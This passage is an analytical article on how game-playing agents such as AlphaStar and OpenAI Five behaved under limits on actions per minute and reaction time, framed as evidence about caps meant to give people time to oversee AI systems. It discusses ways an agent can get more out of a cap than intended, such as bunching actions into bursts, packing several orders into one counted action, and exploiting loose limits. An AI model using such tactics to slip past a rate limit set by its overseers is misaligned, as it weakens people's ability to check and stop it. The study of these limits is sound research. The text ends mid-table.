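# How game-playing AI agents behave under limits on their actions and reactions, and what this shows about caps meant to protect human oversight

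## What is an action cap, and how could an agent respond to one?

An action cap is a limit on how many actions an artificial agent may take in a given time. Most of the evidence on how agents behave under such limits comes from video games, where researchers slowed their programs down to make matches against people fair. The best-known cases, from 2018 and 2019, are AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built to play Dota 2. These limits are fair-play caps, which hold an AI player to roughly human speed. An oversight cap would be meant to give people time to notice, check and stop what an AI system does. Whether we can learn anything about oversight caps from the game results depends on what agents do with the actions a cap leaves them.

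### The games and the agents

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who act at the same time rather than in turns. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers minerals and gas, constructs buildings, raises an army and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that opened the game to AI researchers, reports that the game updates 22.4 times a second at fast speed and lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Players see only the ground near their own units, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. They spend long stretches building and scouting, but when the armies meet, a few seconds can decide the game. In those seconds a good player gives separate orders to many individual units, which players call micromanagement. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to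 humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) points out that an outnumbered army can win through better control.

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one "hero". A team wins by destroying a particular structure in the enemy base. Here too most of the map is hidden, and players spend much of the game collecting gold and strengthening their heroes between group fights. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game takes about 45 minutes. They regard reaction time as the key measure of human dexterity in Dota 2, and actions per minute as the key measure in games like StarCraft, where each player commands many units.

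StarCraft's designers built the game around the limited speed of human hands. Earlier StarCraft programs ignored that limit, and some took tens of thousands of actions a minute. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues argue in the 2019 AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that such speed makes comparison with people hard and spoils certain strategies. They therefore capped their agent's actions, and hypothesised that the cap would change its behaviour by creating "an action economy that requires prioritising actions".

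How an agent learned affects whether the hypothesis is likely to hold. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training then adjusts its policy (the function that turns observations into actions) to make choices that led to more reward more probable. OpenAI Five learned this way by playing against itself, with a reward for winning and smaller rewards for things like gathering resources. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar by imitation, to predict what the player would do next in 971,000 recorded human games. It then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a penalty for drifting from the imitated policy. An agent trained by imitation can copy human timing and wasted actions whether or not there is a cap. Reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to avoid wasted actions, but only where they make it lose games.

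### Counting actions

The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM). In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues put the human range at 30 to 300, with professionals often spiking above 500. *Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II*, a 2020 analysis by Peters, Esfandiari and West, found an average of 90 across 45,834 recorded games between people.

An APM figure depends on the period it covers and on how actions are counted. In one match of December 2018, the professional player MaNa averaged 270 APM over the whole game and 615 over his fastest five seconds, by Korzekwa's count. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, a page in a players' encyclopedia, says that no standard algorithm exists. Sc2gears' *APM Types*, the manual of a program for analysing recorded games, describes some of the possible choices. Sc2gears omits camera movements and, by default, the first 90 seconds of a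 game. It can use real time or the game's own clock, which runs about 1.38 times faster at the usual speed setting. For several versions, the game itself swapped the labels for APM and effective APM.

Effective actions per minute, or EPM, leaves out the actions that a set of rules judges redundant. The rules in Sc2gears discard, among other things, an order that the player repeats within about 0.42 seconds, a command that the player cancels within about 0.83 seconds, and a quick reselection of the same units with no order to follow. The share of waste is then

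redundancy = (APM − EPM) / APM,

so a player with 200 APM and 160 EPM has a redundancy of 20%. Both measures remain in use. *DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing language-model agents, scores its StarCraft II players on APM and EPM alike.

Surplus actions have several causes. MaNa reached his peak action rate early in the game by flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building without ordering either to do anything new. Korzekwa guesses that he was warming up his fingers, watching two things at once, or keeping busy while little was going on. Peters and his co-authors mention players who click repeatedly to keep up a tempo, and they cite 2017 interviews in which players described their surplus actions in the first two minutes as a warm-up. Holding down a key also inflates the count, because it repeats the command many times a second. Some repetition is useful,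 since a repeated command is more likely to get through on a poor connection, according to Liquipedia.

These clicks barely affect how well a person plays. Korzekwa played one match against the game's built-in opponent with deliberate spam at 130 APM and one without it at 50, and did about equally well in both, though he did not keep up the spam during combat. But under a binding cap, meaning one that the agent reaches, a redundant click takes the place of another action. EPM is only a rough measure of this waste because its rules are based on the pattern of commands, not their consequences, so an order that sends an army to its death counts as effective.

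### Three kinds of limit

A cap over a long window, such as a minute, limits the total number of actions but not their timing. An agent can stay almost idle for fifty seconds and take nearly all its allowed actions in the last ten. A burst limit is a cap over a short window, a few seconds or less, and it restricts how closely actions can bunch together. In their 2017 experiments, Vinyals and colleagues used an extreme version, letting their agents act only once every eight game frames, about 180 APM, which prevented any bunching. A reaction delay is the time between an event and the agent's first possible response. It doesn't limit the number of actions, so an agent with a half-second delay can still issue a hundred commands at once, all based on a situation half a second old. OpenAI Five had both a reaction delay and a fixed pace.

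A short window is often a sliding one, so the count at any instant covers, say, the past five seconds. Unused actions do not carry over. If the limit is ten, an agent that has done nothing for a minute has ten actions available, the same number as one that has been idle for five seconds. An agent benefits from holding back just before a battle, because it can then open with ten actions at once, but it gains nothing by holding back any earlier. With fixed five-second blocks, an agent could take ten actions at the end of one block and ten at the start of the next, making twenty in a moment. A sliding window prevents this. AlphaStar's 2019 cap of 22 actions per five seconds used a short window.

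An invented example shows how much the window matters. Divide a minute into twelve five-second windows, of which two contain battles. In each quiet window the first 5 actions are worth 3 points apiece, for the economy must keep running, and any further ones are worth 0.1. In each battle window the first 40 actions are worth 2 points apiece. One agent may take 120 actions a minute whenever it likes. Another may also take 120, but only as 10 per window. Their best plans look like this:

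| | Free timing: actions | Free timing: points | Ten per window: actions | Ten per window: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet windows | 50 | 150 | 100 | 155 |
| Two battle windows | 70 | 140 | 20 | 40 |
| Whole minute | 120 | 290 | 120 | 195 |

Both agents act at 120 APM, but the one with the burst limit earns 95 fewer points, a third less, because useful actions are spread unevenly through the game. If a battle offered only 10 useful actions instead of 40, both agents would earn 195 points.

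A burst limit alone also gives an agent little reason to avoid wasted actions in quiet periods, while a long-window cap gives it a strong one. Under the burst limit, the agent takes 50 filler actions in the quiet windows, worth 5 points in total. Skipping them would lower its APM from 120 to 70 but gain it nothing, because it cannot save those actions for a battle. Under the long-window cap, where the agent can time its actions freely, each filler action would displace a battle action worth 2 points.

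The example assumes that the agent knows when the battles will come. In a game with hidden information, it has to guess. If it saves 70 actions for an attack that never comes, it wastes them just as it would by spending them on useless clicks.

### Possible responses, and how to recognise them

Many caps have no effect because the agent never reaches them. In *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) built an agent from separate modules for tasks such as production, tactics and scouting. Its software environment limited actions per minute (APM) for fairness. When the modules propose more actions than the limit allows, a scheduler has to rank them. But the agent "uses little APM", so the scheduler carried out the oldest proposal first. Researchers studying how agents ration their actions first need to check how often the agent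 reaches its limit.

If the cap does bind, the simplest result is that the agent plays as before, minus some of its actions, and becomes weaker. This shows up as a lower win rate or a lower Elo rating (the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other). A small loss of strength is harder to interpret than a large one, because the agent may have adapted well or the actions it gave up may have been worth little.

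The agent might instead drop wasted actions. To show this, a study would have to find less redundancy with the cap than without it. Low redundancy under the cap isn't enough, because a program doesn't need to warm up its fingers as human players do and may never have made redundant actions. There is some reason to expect waste in programs that run without limits, though. In the 2020 analysis by Peters and colleagues, StarCraft II programs that played each other without human speed limits averaged 3,465 actions per minute, and their speed correlated only weakly with their rating (0.15, against 0.65 among people).

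Moving actions to decisive moments is the response that matters most for oversight and the easiest to misdiagnose. A burst of activity in battle does not prove that an agent saved actions for it. The agent of Lee and colleagues gave combat orders in bursts even though its cap did not bind, because its scripted micromanagement module ran only when enemies were near. A rise in the share of actions that fall in battle can also mislead. In the invented minute, an uncapped agent that takes 40 actions in every window takes 480 in total, of which 80 (17%) fall in battle, and earns 345 points. If it is capped at 120 actions with free timing, its best plan puts 70 of them (58%) in battle. The share more than triples, but the agent takes fewer battle actions than before, because it has only dropped filler actions and cut its fighting slightly. It loses three-quarters of its actions but only 16% of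 its points. Showing that actions moved to battle therefore requires the number of battle actions as well as their share. That number has to rise when the cap is introduced, or at least when a long-window cap replaces a burst limit with the same total.

The remaining response is to pack more into each counted action, and how much an agent can pack depends on what the cap counts. To move a unit in StarCraft II, a person may press a key, hold another and click. The 2017 research interface combines those three inputs into one action. In AlphaStar's interface, one action could also address any subset of the agent's units, join a queue or repeat itself. In the invented minute, suppose one counted action could carry four battle orders. The agent limited to ten actions per window could then give all 40 useful orders in each battle, so the burst limit would no longer constrain it there. It would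 earn 315 points, more than the 290 that free timing gives without packing.

Current benchmarks for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard differ in what they count as one action. *GameWorld* (2026) permits exactly one action per model response, but counts a key combination as one action. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast such agents work, clicking a field, typing text and pressing Enter in a single request counts as one batch and three actions, and the typed text is one action however long it is. *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark built on the game League of Legends, lets a response contain several actions, which run in sequence while the game carries on, so a cap on responses would only loosely limit actions. An agent that packs actions together in that setting doesn't see the screen again until the whole sequence has finished, so its last action may respond to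 a situation that has passed. To detect packing, one can compare the number of orders, or of units they affect, per counted action with and without the cap.

All four tests need the same agent in both conditions. Comparisons between different programs, such as the correlation among uncapped programs, can't separate the effect of speed from the effects of the programs' other differences. Comparing successive versions of AlphaStar has the same problem, because DeepMind changed the agent's view of the map and its training along with its cap.

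The AlphaStar paper contains two relevant experiments. In one, Vinyals and colleagues had the agent that had learned only by imitation play against itself under action limits from zero to twice the standard one. This measures how much a cap immediately weakens an agent that has had no chance to adjust. The other was an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Using a single map and a shortened training run, they compared agents at 0, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200% of the standard limit and with no limit, and rated each against a common set of test opponents. These agents could adapt to their caps during training, so this experiment is the better guide to what a system would do if its developers trained it under a cap. Both experiments measured how well the agents played, but neither recorded how they used the actions still available to them, so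 evidence for the other three responses has to come from the games themselves.

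## Did AlphaStar save its actions for battles in 2018?

AlphaStar first faced professional players in December 2018. It won five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch on 12 December and, after another week of training, five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz on 19 December. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reported the ten wins on 24 January 2019, after DeepMind had kept them secret for more than a month. MaNa beat a new version of the agent in a live game that day.

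TLO was the easier opponent. StarCraft II has three "races", each with its own units, and both sides played Protoss on the same map in every game. TLO normally plays Zerg, whereas MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, according to DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019). DeepMind had trained a large population of agents against one another, and each player faced a different one in every game, so a weakness he found in one game might be gone in the next.

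In the ten December games, the agent also received a list of every visible unit anywhere on the map, with its position and health, while the human players, TLO and MaNa, had to move a camera from place to place. The version that lost in January also had a camera and could see and act only within its frame.

Scientific American reported that critics attributed AlphaStar's wins to superhuman speed and precision. DeepMind had put the agent's average at 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and argued that it had won by making better decisions. But AlphaStar acted very fast during battles, despite its modest average. It may have been saving its actions for battles, or it may have had little to do the rest of the time. Which is more likely depends on how tight its limits were.

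### Four limits at once

Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, stated the limits in a public question session the day after the broadcast. There were four, and they applied together:

| Window | Limit in APM | Actions allowed | Actions at an even 300 APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 | 25 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 | 75 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 | 150 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 | 300 |

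If the agent issued more actions than the limits allowed, the software ignored the excess. Vinyals said his team had based the limits on human statistics and had consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's developer.

The agent could take 50 of its 300 actions per minute within five seconds, twice an even share. It didn't have to slow down much after such a burst. It could take another 50 actions over the next ten seconds, 60 over the fifteen seconds after that, and 140 in the remaining half-minute. It would then use all 300 actions without its pace dropping below 240 APM.

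Within the five seconds, only the time needed to compute each action limited how fast the agent could act. David Silver, who answered questions alongside Vinyals, said this took about 50 milliseconds per action. If the network computed its actions one at a time, it could use all 50 in two and a half seconds, a rate of 1,200 APM, and then wait for the window to end.

Viewers saw APM readings that high in the fourth game against MaNa, though for a different reason. AlphaStar fought a long battle with Stalkers, walking units that can teleport a short distance. It attacked from three sides at once and pulled damaged Stalkers out of danger one by one. The game's own counter passed 1,000 APM and at moments 1,500, and many people concluded that the agent had broken its limits. That counter averages over the last five seconds, so bunching actions within those five seconds would not raise the reading.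 Vinyals attributed the high readings to the game counting some actions more than once. An order with a target, such as attacking a particular unit, counts as two actions, and selecting a unit counts as one. Fifty targeted orders in five seconds would therefore appear as 1,200 APM, or as 1,800 if the game also recorded a selection before each order. The agent could therefore have produced those readings while staying within its limits.

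### Learned waits

AlphaStar could have saved actions for battles, had that been useful, by waiting longer between actions in quiet periods and hardly at all in battle. With each action, the network also chose how many game steps to wait before it looked at the game again, which committed it to a run of no-ops (steps in which it did nothing). It learned these waits from recordings of human games, which is why it clicked at a roughly human rate. Reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten them wherever that won more games. Silver described the waits in answer to a question about saving money, explaining that an agent can commit to several no-ops in a row to afford an expensive building.

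The waits averaged 250 milliseconds and made up most of the agent's reaction delay. Computing the action took about 50 more, and passing messages to and from the game another 50, for an average total of 350. Individual delays varied a good deal because AlphaStar did not see new events until its current wait ended. It could respond almost at once to something that happened just before the end of a wait, but took much longer if the event came just after a long wait had begun. One viewer read delays as short as 67 milliseconds off DeepMind's chart.

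This made saving actions risky. If the agent waits longer between actions to use fewer of them, it also looks at the game less often and may miss the start of the battle it is saving for. Shortening its waits during a fight lets it both act more often and react faster. Reinforcement learning could therefore have favored shorter waits in battle whether or not there was a cap.

### What the recorded games contain

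DeepMind released recordings of all eleven games, and Korzekwa measured the players' speed in the five against MaNa. In the second game, MaNa averaged 270 APM and peaked at 615, while AlphaStar averaged 180 and peaked at 495. But MaNa's peak came from idle flicking early in the game, whereas AlphaStar's came during the battle that probably decided it. In those seconds, AlphaStar kept its units bunched as they moved into MaNa's base, concentrated their fire on the most vulnerable defenders, and used flying units to lift other defenders into the air, where they could not fight. Once most of MaNa's army was gone, it attacked his workers. It also gave a few orders to its own factories.

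To find out how fast people act in battle, Korzekwa reviewed 15 recordings of professional tournament games. He picked games with players whom users of a StarCraft forum considered exceptionally fast. For each player, he noted the three highest five-second peaks in actions per minute (APM) and whether the player was fighting at the time, then measured two to four more stretches of combat. These professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside battle but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it, with a few higher values. One player won with a combat peak of only 215.

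AlphaStar was well above that range. Over the five games against MaNa, it exceeded 400 APM in combat for five seconds on 14 occasions, and on six it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. Even in the win where it was slowest, it peaked at just under 500.

People reach their highest rates outside battle because the actions there are easier than picking single units out of a moving crowd and giving each a different order. Serral, a leading player at the time, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds while ordering new units at his base, and about a third of those actions came from holding down a key. Peters and colleagues found even higher rates in recordings of ordinary ranked games, including a spike of 1,479 APM that came entirely from cycling through groups of buildings. They regarded switching that fast as typical of bots.

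Korzekwa acknowledged that his method was rough. He judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he was not an expert at the game. His software misplaced events by a few seconds, a serious error when each measurement covers only five seconds. In most of the fastest human battles, players mixed combat orders with orders to build new units, which he could not cleanly separate. He therefore claimed only that he had found no person who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat. The count of 14 bursts could easily be off by a few. The broader difference is harder to dismiss, because he had sought out fast players, and a more typical sample of professionals would probably have fought more slowly.

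### Was the agent holding back?

Korzekwa thought that AlphaStar "seems to reserve a substantial portion of its limited actions budget" for the critical moment. If so, the agent had learned to save actions, which helps under a cap that counts them over a long window. But saving actions helps only if those taken in quiet periods leave fewer for battle, and the four limits were too loose for that to happen often.

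An agent playing at a steady 264 APM or less could open any battle with the largest burst the limits allow, 50 actions in five seconds, without first slowing down to save actions. The 30-second limit is the most likely to prevent such a burst. It allows 160 actions, so the agent must have taken no more than 110 in the 25 seconds before the burst, which is a pace of 264 APM. The 15-second and 60-second limits permit a slightly faster pace.

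For a longer fight, the agent would have had to save actions, but only briefly. Ten seconds at 600 APM use all 100 actions allowed in 15 seconds, so the agent would have had to do nothing in the five seconds before the fight. Until then, it could still have played at 240 APM.

AlphaStar averaged 180 APM in the second game, well below either figure. That average includes the battles, so its pace in the quiet periods was lower still. Its peak of 495 APM comes to about 41 actions in five seconds, when the limit was 50. On these numbers, neither the five-second limit nor the average pace allowed over a minute constrained it in that game. Korzekwa published only five-second peaks and a whole-game average, so the data don't rule out that AlphaStar hit the 15-second or 30-second limit during a busy stretch.

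The limits counted the agent's own actions, while Korzekwa counted commands in the recordings, and the two may not match one for one. DeepMind's average of 277 APM over all the games is close to the one-minute limit of 300, but it probably reflects a more generous count than Korzekwa's. DeepMind's figure for MaNa was also about one and a half times Korzekwa's, though DeepMind averaged over different games. Vinyals and Silver gave rough figures for the agent's own actions. Vinyals said that an average game took about 1,000 actions and that training games lasted about ten minutes, which works out at 100 actions a minute. Silver's average wait of a quarter of a second would give at most 240. These rates are far apart, but either would have left the agent free to open a battle with a full burst.

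The cap may have limited the agent in some of the other battles. The six bursts above 500 APM came near the limit of 50 actions in five seconds, and the agent may have reached it in the fight with the Stalkers. Even then, a few quiet seconds beforehand were enough to make all 50 actions available.

A simpler explanation for the pattern in the recordings is that battles offer more useful things to do. Even an agent with no limits would act more often when forty units are fighting than when it is waiting for a building to finish. AlphaStar differs from the professionals in when its action rate is highest, but that may have more to do with how each of them controlled the game than with saving actions. The agent had no keys to hold down and did not need to switch between groups of units to check on them, so it took none of the actions that raise human rates outside battle.

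DeepMind published no comparison with an agent trained in the same way without limits, so there is no evidence that the cap caused the pattern. The recordings could still provide a weaker test. AlphaStar often chose when to attack, so if it was saving actions for battles, it should have slowed down more shortly before battles it started than before surprise attacks by its opponent. Korzekwa did not report checking for this.

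If the agent ever had to ration its actions, it most likely did so in the game it lost. The January version, which played that game, had to use actions to move its camera, and Vinyals estimated that a game with camera moves contains two to three times as many moves as one without. His figure of 1,000 actions in ten minutes would then rise to 200 to 300 actions a minute, which is close to the cap. Vinyals did not say whether camera moves counted towards the cap, but if they did, they left the agent fewer actions for fighting.

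That game did go differently. MaNa kept flying a transport with a few strong units into the edge of AlphaStar's base and out again, and each time the agent marched its whole army back to meet it. Korzekwa thought the agent was less able than its predecessors to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its forces. A shortage of actions could produce this behaviour, but so could a narrower view or too little practice. The January agent had trained for only seven days, half as long as the ones that beat MaNa in December. In the population's internal games, agents with that little training lost to the December agents 94% of the time. Silver said he could not tell which difference was to blame. Extra actions would not have corrected the agent's worst mistake, which was to chase the transport with three flying units that cannot shoot at aircraft, when a single unit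 of another type could have brought it down.

### Spam clicking and the choice of limits

Vinyals admitted that AlphaStar wasted actions, which he attributed to imitation. It repeated movement orders, gave its workers needless commands, and flickered its camera early in the game. He also said that its effective actions per minute (EPM) were substantially lower than its total actions per minute (APM). Reinforcement learning had evidently not removed these habits, as one would expect under such loose limits.

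Some critics thought the habit also explained why the limits were loose. In their account, DeepMind first tried a stricter cap, but the agent had learned from people to spam clicks. It used up its allowance on useless clicks and had too few actions left to fight with, so it learned badly. DeepMind then raised the cap to let training proceed, and the agent later learned to use the extra actions, which had been meant for spam, to fight at superhuman speed.

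Parts of this account fit what DeepMind disclosed. Vinyals confirmed the spamming and said the team had trained early agents at very low APM. On 29 January 2019, DeepMind added a note to its announcement conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player. But the critics' account depends on the claim that DeepMind loosened the cap because spam was getting in the way of training, and they had no evidence for that. Vinyals said the cap's values came from human statistics.

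That explanation is enough to account for the problem, because human statistics include wasted actions. TLO averaged 678 APM because, according to DeepMind's note, he used rapid-fire keys and an unusual way of assigning units to groups. The professionals in Korzekwa's sample reached 550 to 600 APM when they were not fighting. AlphaStar's limit of 600 APM over five seconds is close to that figure and about twice what they usually reached in combat. A cap set at the highest rate people achieve, regardless of what they are doing at the time, gives a program a large surplus of actions for battle. The counting method also adds some uncertainty, but if one AlphaStar action left several commands in the recording, its limit was even looser in human terms.

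### How much the speed was worth

When asked whether AlphaStar had won by its decisions or its mechanics, MaNa said mechanics, because the games had few crucial decisions and AlphaStar had won whenever the two armies were of similar size. He thought its strategy was weak in one respect, since it relied so heavily on winning with basic units that it hardly developed better ones. In the Stalker battle, for example, MaNa's army was built around Immortals, heavy units that normally beat Stalkers easily, so a person commanding the Stalkers would have been expected to lose.

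He also gave a reason unrelated to speed. He knew nothing about his opponent, misread its early moves as preparations for an all-out attack, and defended so heavily that he neglected his economy. TLO found the agents poor at handling narrow passages and worse at multitasking than he had expected. He pointed out that fast fighting could be risky under a cap, because an agent that uses all its actions on one battle leaves itself open elsewhere. AlphaStar's limits were so loose that it would seldom have faced this risk.

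DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions, and cited its low average APM, its reaction delay of 350 milliseconds, and a test in which a version with a camera was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map. The test is reasonable evidence that AlphaStar didn't need to see the whole map. It shows little about the effect of speed, because DeepMind rated both versions in games against other agents, which were also fast. To learn how much of AlphaStar's strength came from its bursts of actions, DeepMind would have had to lower the limit on actions per five seconds and see how many games the agent still won.

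Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than its critics believed. In a comment on his analysis, a former semi-professional player objected that the debate had misunderstood the advantage. People can press keys at 600 APM, as MaNa did when switching rapidly between groups, but they cannot work out 600 useful orders a minute. On this view, AlphaStar's speed in battle was the same skill that separates professionals from amateurs, not a mechanical trick.

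This argument is partly right, but it overlooks the difference between tapping two keys in a practised rhythm and clicking accurately on small moving targets. Other commenters argued that AlphaStar never misses a click, so it would keep an advantage over a person even at the same action rate. Both arguments imply that capping an agent at the human rate does not bring it down to human strength if it thinks faster and aims better than a person, because it gets more out of each action.

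DeepMind tightened the limits before AlphaStar played on the public servers in July 2019, and the version it described later that year was held to 22 actions per five seconds. Before that change, a viewer had asked Vinyals whether an agent restricted to something like 100 APM would have to find cleverer strategies, since it could no longer rely on micromanagement. He replied that the early agents trained at very low APM "did not micro at all", so they were not saving their few actions for battles. He gave no figures, and agents at that stage may not have been good enough to fight well at any speed. But his remark suggests that when actions are very scarce, agents may give up micromanagement first, perhaps because it takes dozens of precise orders to improve a battle, while a single order can start a building or send out an army.

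## Did AlphaStar use its actions better under the tighter cap of 2019?

In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft II's public servers under a tighter cap on its actions. It wasted a much smaller share of its actions than people did, and it bunched them less. The cap probably explains little of this. Repeated actions did not count toward it, the agent seems to have stayed below it much of the time, and the agent played almost as well when DeepMind halved the cap in an experiment.

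### The new limits

DeepMind placed a monitoring layer between the agent and the game that let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions per five-second window, less than half the 50 that the 2018 agent could take. Over a full minute, the maximum fell only from 300 actions to 264 (12 windows of 22). The new cap set no separate limit for longer periods, so AlphaStar had almost no way to save actions for decisive moments, though the cap could still have led it to waste fewer actions once a battle had begun.

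According to a footnote to DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, the game's counter could still show one agent action as up to three, so the 22 actions allowed every five seconds could show as 66, or 792 APM. Each camera move used one of the 22 actions but added nothing to the counter.

Camera moves took up a considerable share of the actions AlphaStar was allowed. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) analysed recordings of 90 of the agent's games and found that camera moves made up about 32% of its actions when it played Protoss. If the share was as high in battle, the agent had about 15 actions per window left for orders.

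As in 2018, the agent chose how long to wait before it looked at the game again. Vinyals and colleagues report an average wait of about 370 milliseconds, with some waits lasting seconds, plus about 110 milliseconds of network and computing delays in live games. At one action every 370 milliseconds, the agent would take 13 or 14 actions per five-second window, well short of the cap of 22. To reach the cap, it had to keep its average wait below about 227 milliseconds for five seconds. It may well have done so in busy stretches, since a diagram in the paper gives a typical wait of around 200 milliseconds. The 2018 agent had waited 250 milliseconds on average. One would expect a slower pace under a tighter cap, but the new agent also had to work with a camera and had trained differently.

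Under these limits, AlphaStar reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, the game's three races. These ratings put it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. It won 61 of the 90 games in this final evaluation.

TLO, who had lost to the agent in 2018, wrote in a statement for the paper that its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that overall it felt very fair. By then he had joined the team, advised it on the limits and co-authored the paper, so his judgment was not independent. MaNa, whom DeepMind also thanked for his advice, thought the caps and the camera made for compelling games, though he could still spot weaknesses.

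### Less waste than people, and smaller bursts

Vinyals and colleagues published average speeds for AlphaStar and for people on the same servers, as the game itself counted them. The effective share is EPM divided by APM:

| Race | AlphaStar: APM | AlphaStar: EPM | AlphaStar: effective share | People: APM | People: EPM | People: effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 183 | 92% | 260 | 174 | 67% |
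| Protoss | 205 | 187 | 91% | 234 | 165 | 71% |
| Zerg | 259 | 211 | 81% | 317 | 205 | 65% |

With every race, AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute (APM) than people but slightly more effective actions per minute (EPM). Liu's own count for the Protoss games shows the same pattern, with 200 APM and 182 EPM for AlphaStar against 247 and 154 for its opponents. About four minutes into one of those games, the human player was at 461 APM but only 48 EPM, while AlphaStar was at 221 for both.

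Liu then multiplied each side's EPM by the share of its actions that were not camera moves, which gave AlphaStar 58% more effective orders per minute than its opponents. This adjustment looks like a mistake, because DeepMind's footnote says that the game leaves camera moves out of APM, and so presumably out of EPM as well. Liu would therefore have subtracted camera moves from totals that never included them. Without the adjustment, AlphaStar's lead is 18%.

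AlphaStar's fastest moments were also closer to its average than human players' were to theirs. A player's 99.9th-percentile EPM is the rate they exceed only 0.1% of the time. AlphaStar's was 487 as Terran, 503 as Protoss and 655 as Zerg, or between 2.7 and 3.1 times its average. The human figures were 671, 739 and 1,259, or between 3.9 and 6.1 times the human average.

Some of that difference comes from how the game counts actions. The highest human reading for Zerg was 4,166 effective actions per minute (EPM), or 69 a second. Nobody can make that many decisions, so the game probably counted the repeats from a held-down key as effective actions. The figures also cover whole games. People reach their highest rates outside battle, as Korzekwa found in professional games, so an agent's rate could vary less than people's over a whole game and still be higher than theirs in a fight.

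### Other reasons for the low waste

AlphaStar's way of controlling the game saves clicks. A person may select a unit by mistake, select it again, or select it just to look at it. AlphaStar selects units and commands them in one step, so it almost never selects one without using it.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that an early version of Tencent's StarCraft II agent had to select units in one step and command them in the next, as people do. After imitation training, about half of its actions were effective. Letting it do both in a single step raised the share to between 80 and 85%. The finished agent, which plays only Zerg, averaged 232 actions per minute, of which 196 (84%) were effective. AlphaStar's share as Zerg was 81%. The description of TStarBot-X's interface mentions delays but no limit on its action rate. If there was none, TStarBot-X wasted about as small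 a share of its actions without a cap as AlphaStar did with one, using a similar interface.

The comparison is not clean, because Han and colleagues may have changed other things between the two versions. They also adjusted the human games from which the agent learned, sampling right-clicks, which people use for almost everything, at a quarter of their natural frequency and no-ops at a fifth. Together with more frequent sampling of rare actions, this raised the imitation agent's win rate against the game's "elite" built-in opponent from 68 to 85%. It probably also reduced needless clicking, though they did not measure that.

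AlphaStar's cap gave the agent no reason to stop repeating orders. The limit applied to "non-duplicate" actions, so an order issued several times counted once. Repeated orders account for much of the difference between APM and EPM.

AlphaStar seems to have got more than three game actions out of some agent actions when it played Zerg. At three game actions each, 22 agent actions in five seconds would give at most 792 actions per minute (APM), yet its 99.9th percentile as Zerg was 823 APM and its maximum was 1,192. As Terran and Protoss, it never exceeded 755. Repeated commands are a likely explanation, because AlphaStar's interface let it issue one action several times and Zerg players often repeat a command to produce many units at once. A shorter counting period could also raise the readings, but probably would have done so for all three races.

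DeepMind published no EPM for an uncapped AlphaStar, so the closest available comparison is with the 2018 agent. In January 2019, Vinyals said that agent's EPM was substantially lower than its APM. This was no longer true of the Terran and Protoss agents later that year. The later agents may therefore have wasted fewer of their actions, but Vinyals gave no EPM figure for the 2018 agent, and the cap was not the only difference between the versions.

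A high EPM does not mean that the agent chose its actions well, either. Liu describes a game in which AlphaStar kept ordering melee units to attack a cannon they could not reach because the opponent had surrounded it with workers. In another game, its army walked back and forth for minutes in front of invisible enemies because AlphaStar never built the unit that would have revealed them, although it had everything it needed to do so.

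In one game, however, each of AlphaStar's actions achieved more than a person's would have, because AlphaStar could not misclick. Small, fast attackers ran in among its workers. A person would normally have fled, but AlphaStar fought back with the workers, pulled each injured one out of the crowd in time, and lost none. To do the same, a person would have had to pick out single units from an overlapping mass and drag the mouse across the screen for every order.

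Liu therefore proposed two other limits. One was a deliberate error rate that would make a few per cent of the agent's orders go wrong. The other was a cap on effective actions, for instance 15 per five seconds, or 180 effective actions per minute (EPM), and later perhaps 150 or 120 EPM. Liu thought a lower limit might lead agents to more efficient strategies. A cap on EPM would make the comparison with people fairer, but it would not discourage redundant actions, since they would not count towards it.

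### How much strength each cap cost

DeepMind's ablation, which trained agents under seven different limits, comes closer to isolating the effect of the cap. Its Elo scale gives 0 points to a program that never acts. Vinyals and colleagues convert a difference in Elo into a chance of winning with

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − B)/400)),

where A and B are the two ratings. As an approximation they also give Φ((A − B)/400), in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two formulas do not agree well for large differences, so the table shows what each predicts for a match between the agent with the standard cap and each of the others:

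| Cap, as a share of the standard one | Actions per five seconds | Elo | Standard agent wins, first formula | Standard agent wins, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 | 73% | 84% |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 | 58% | 62% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 58% | 63% |
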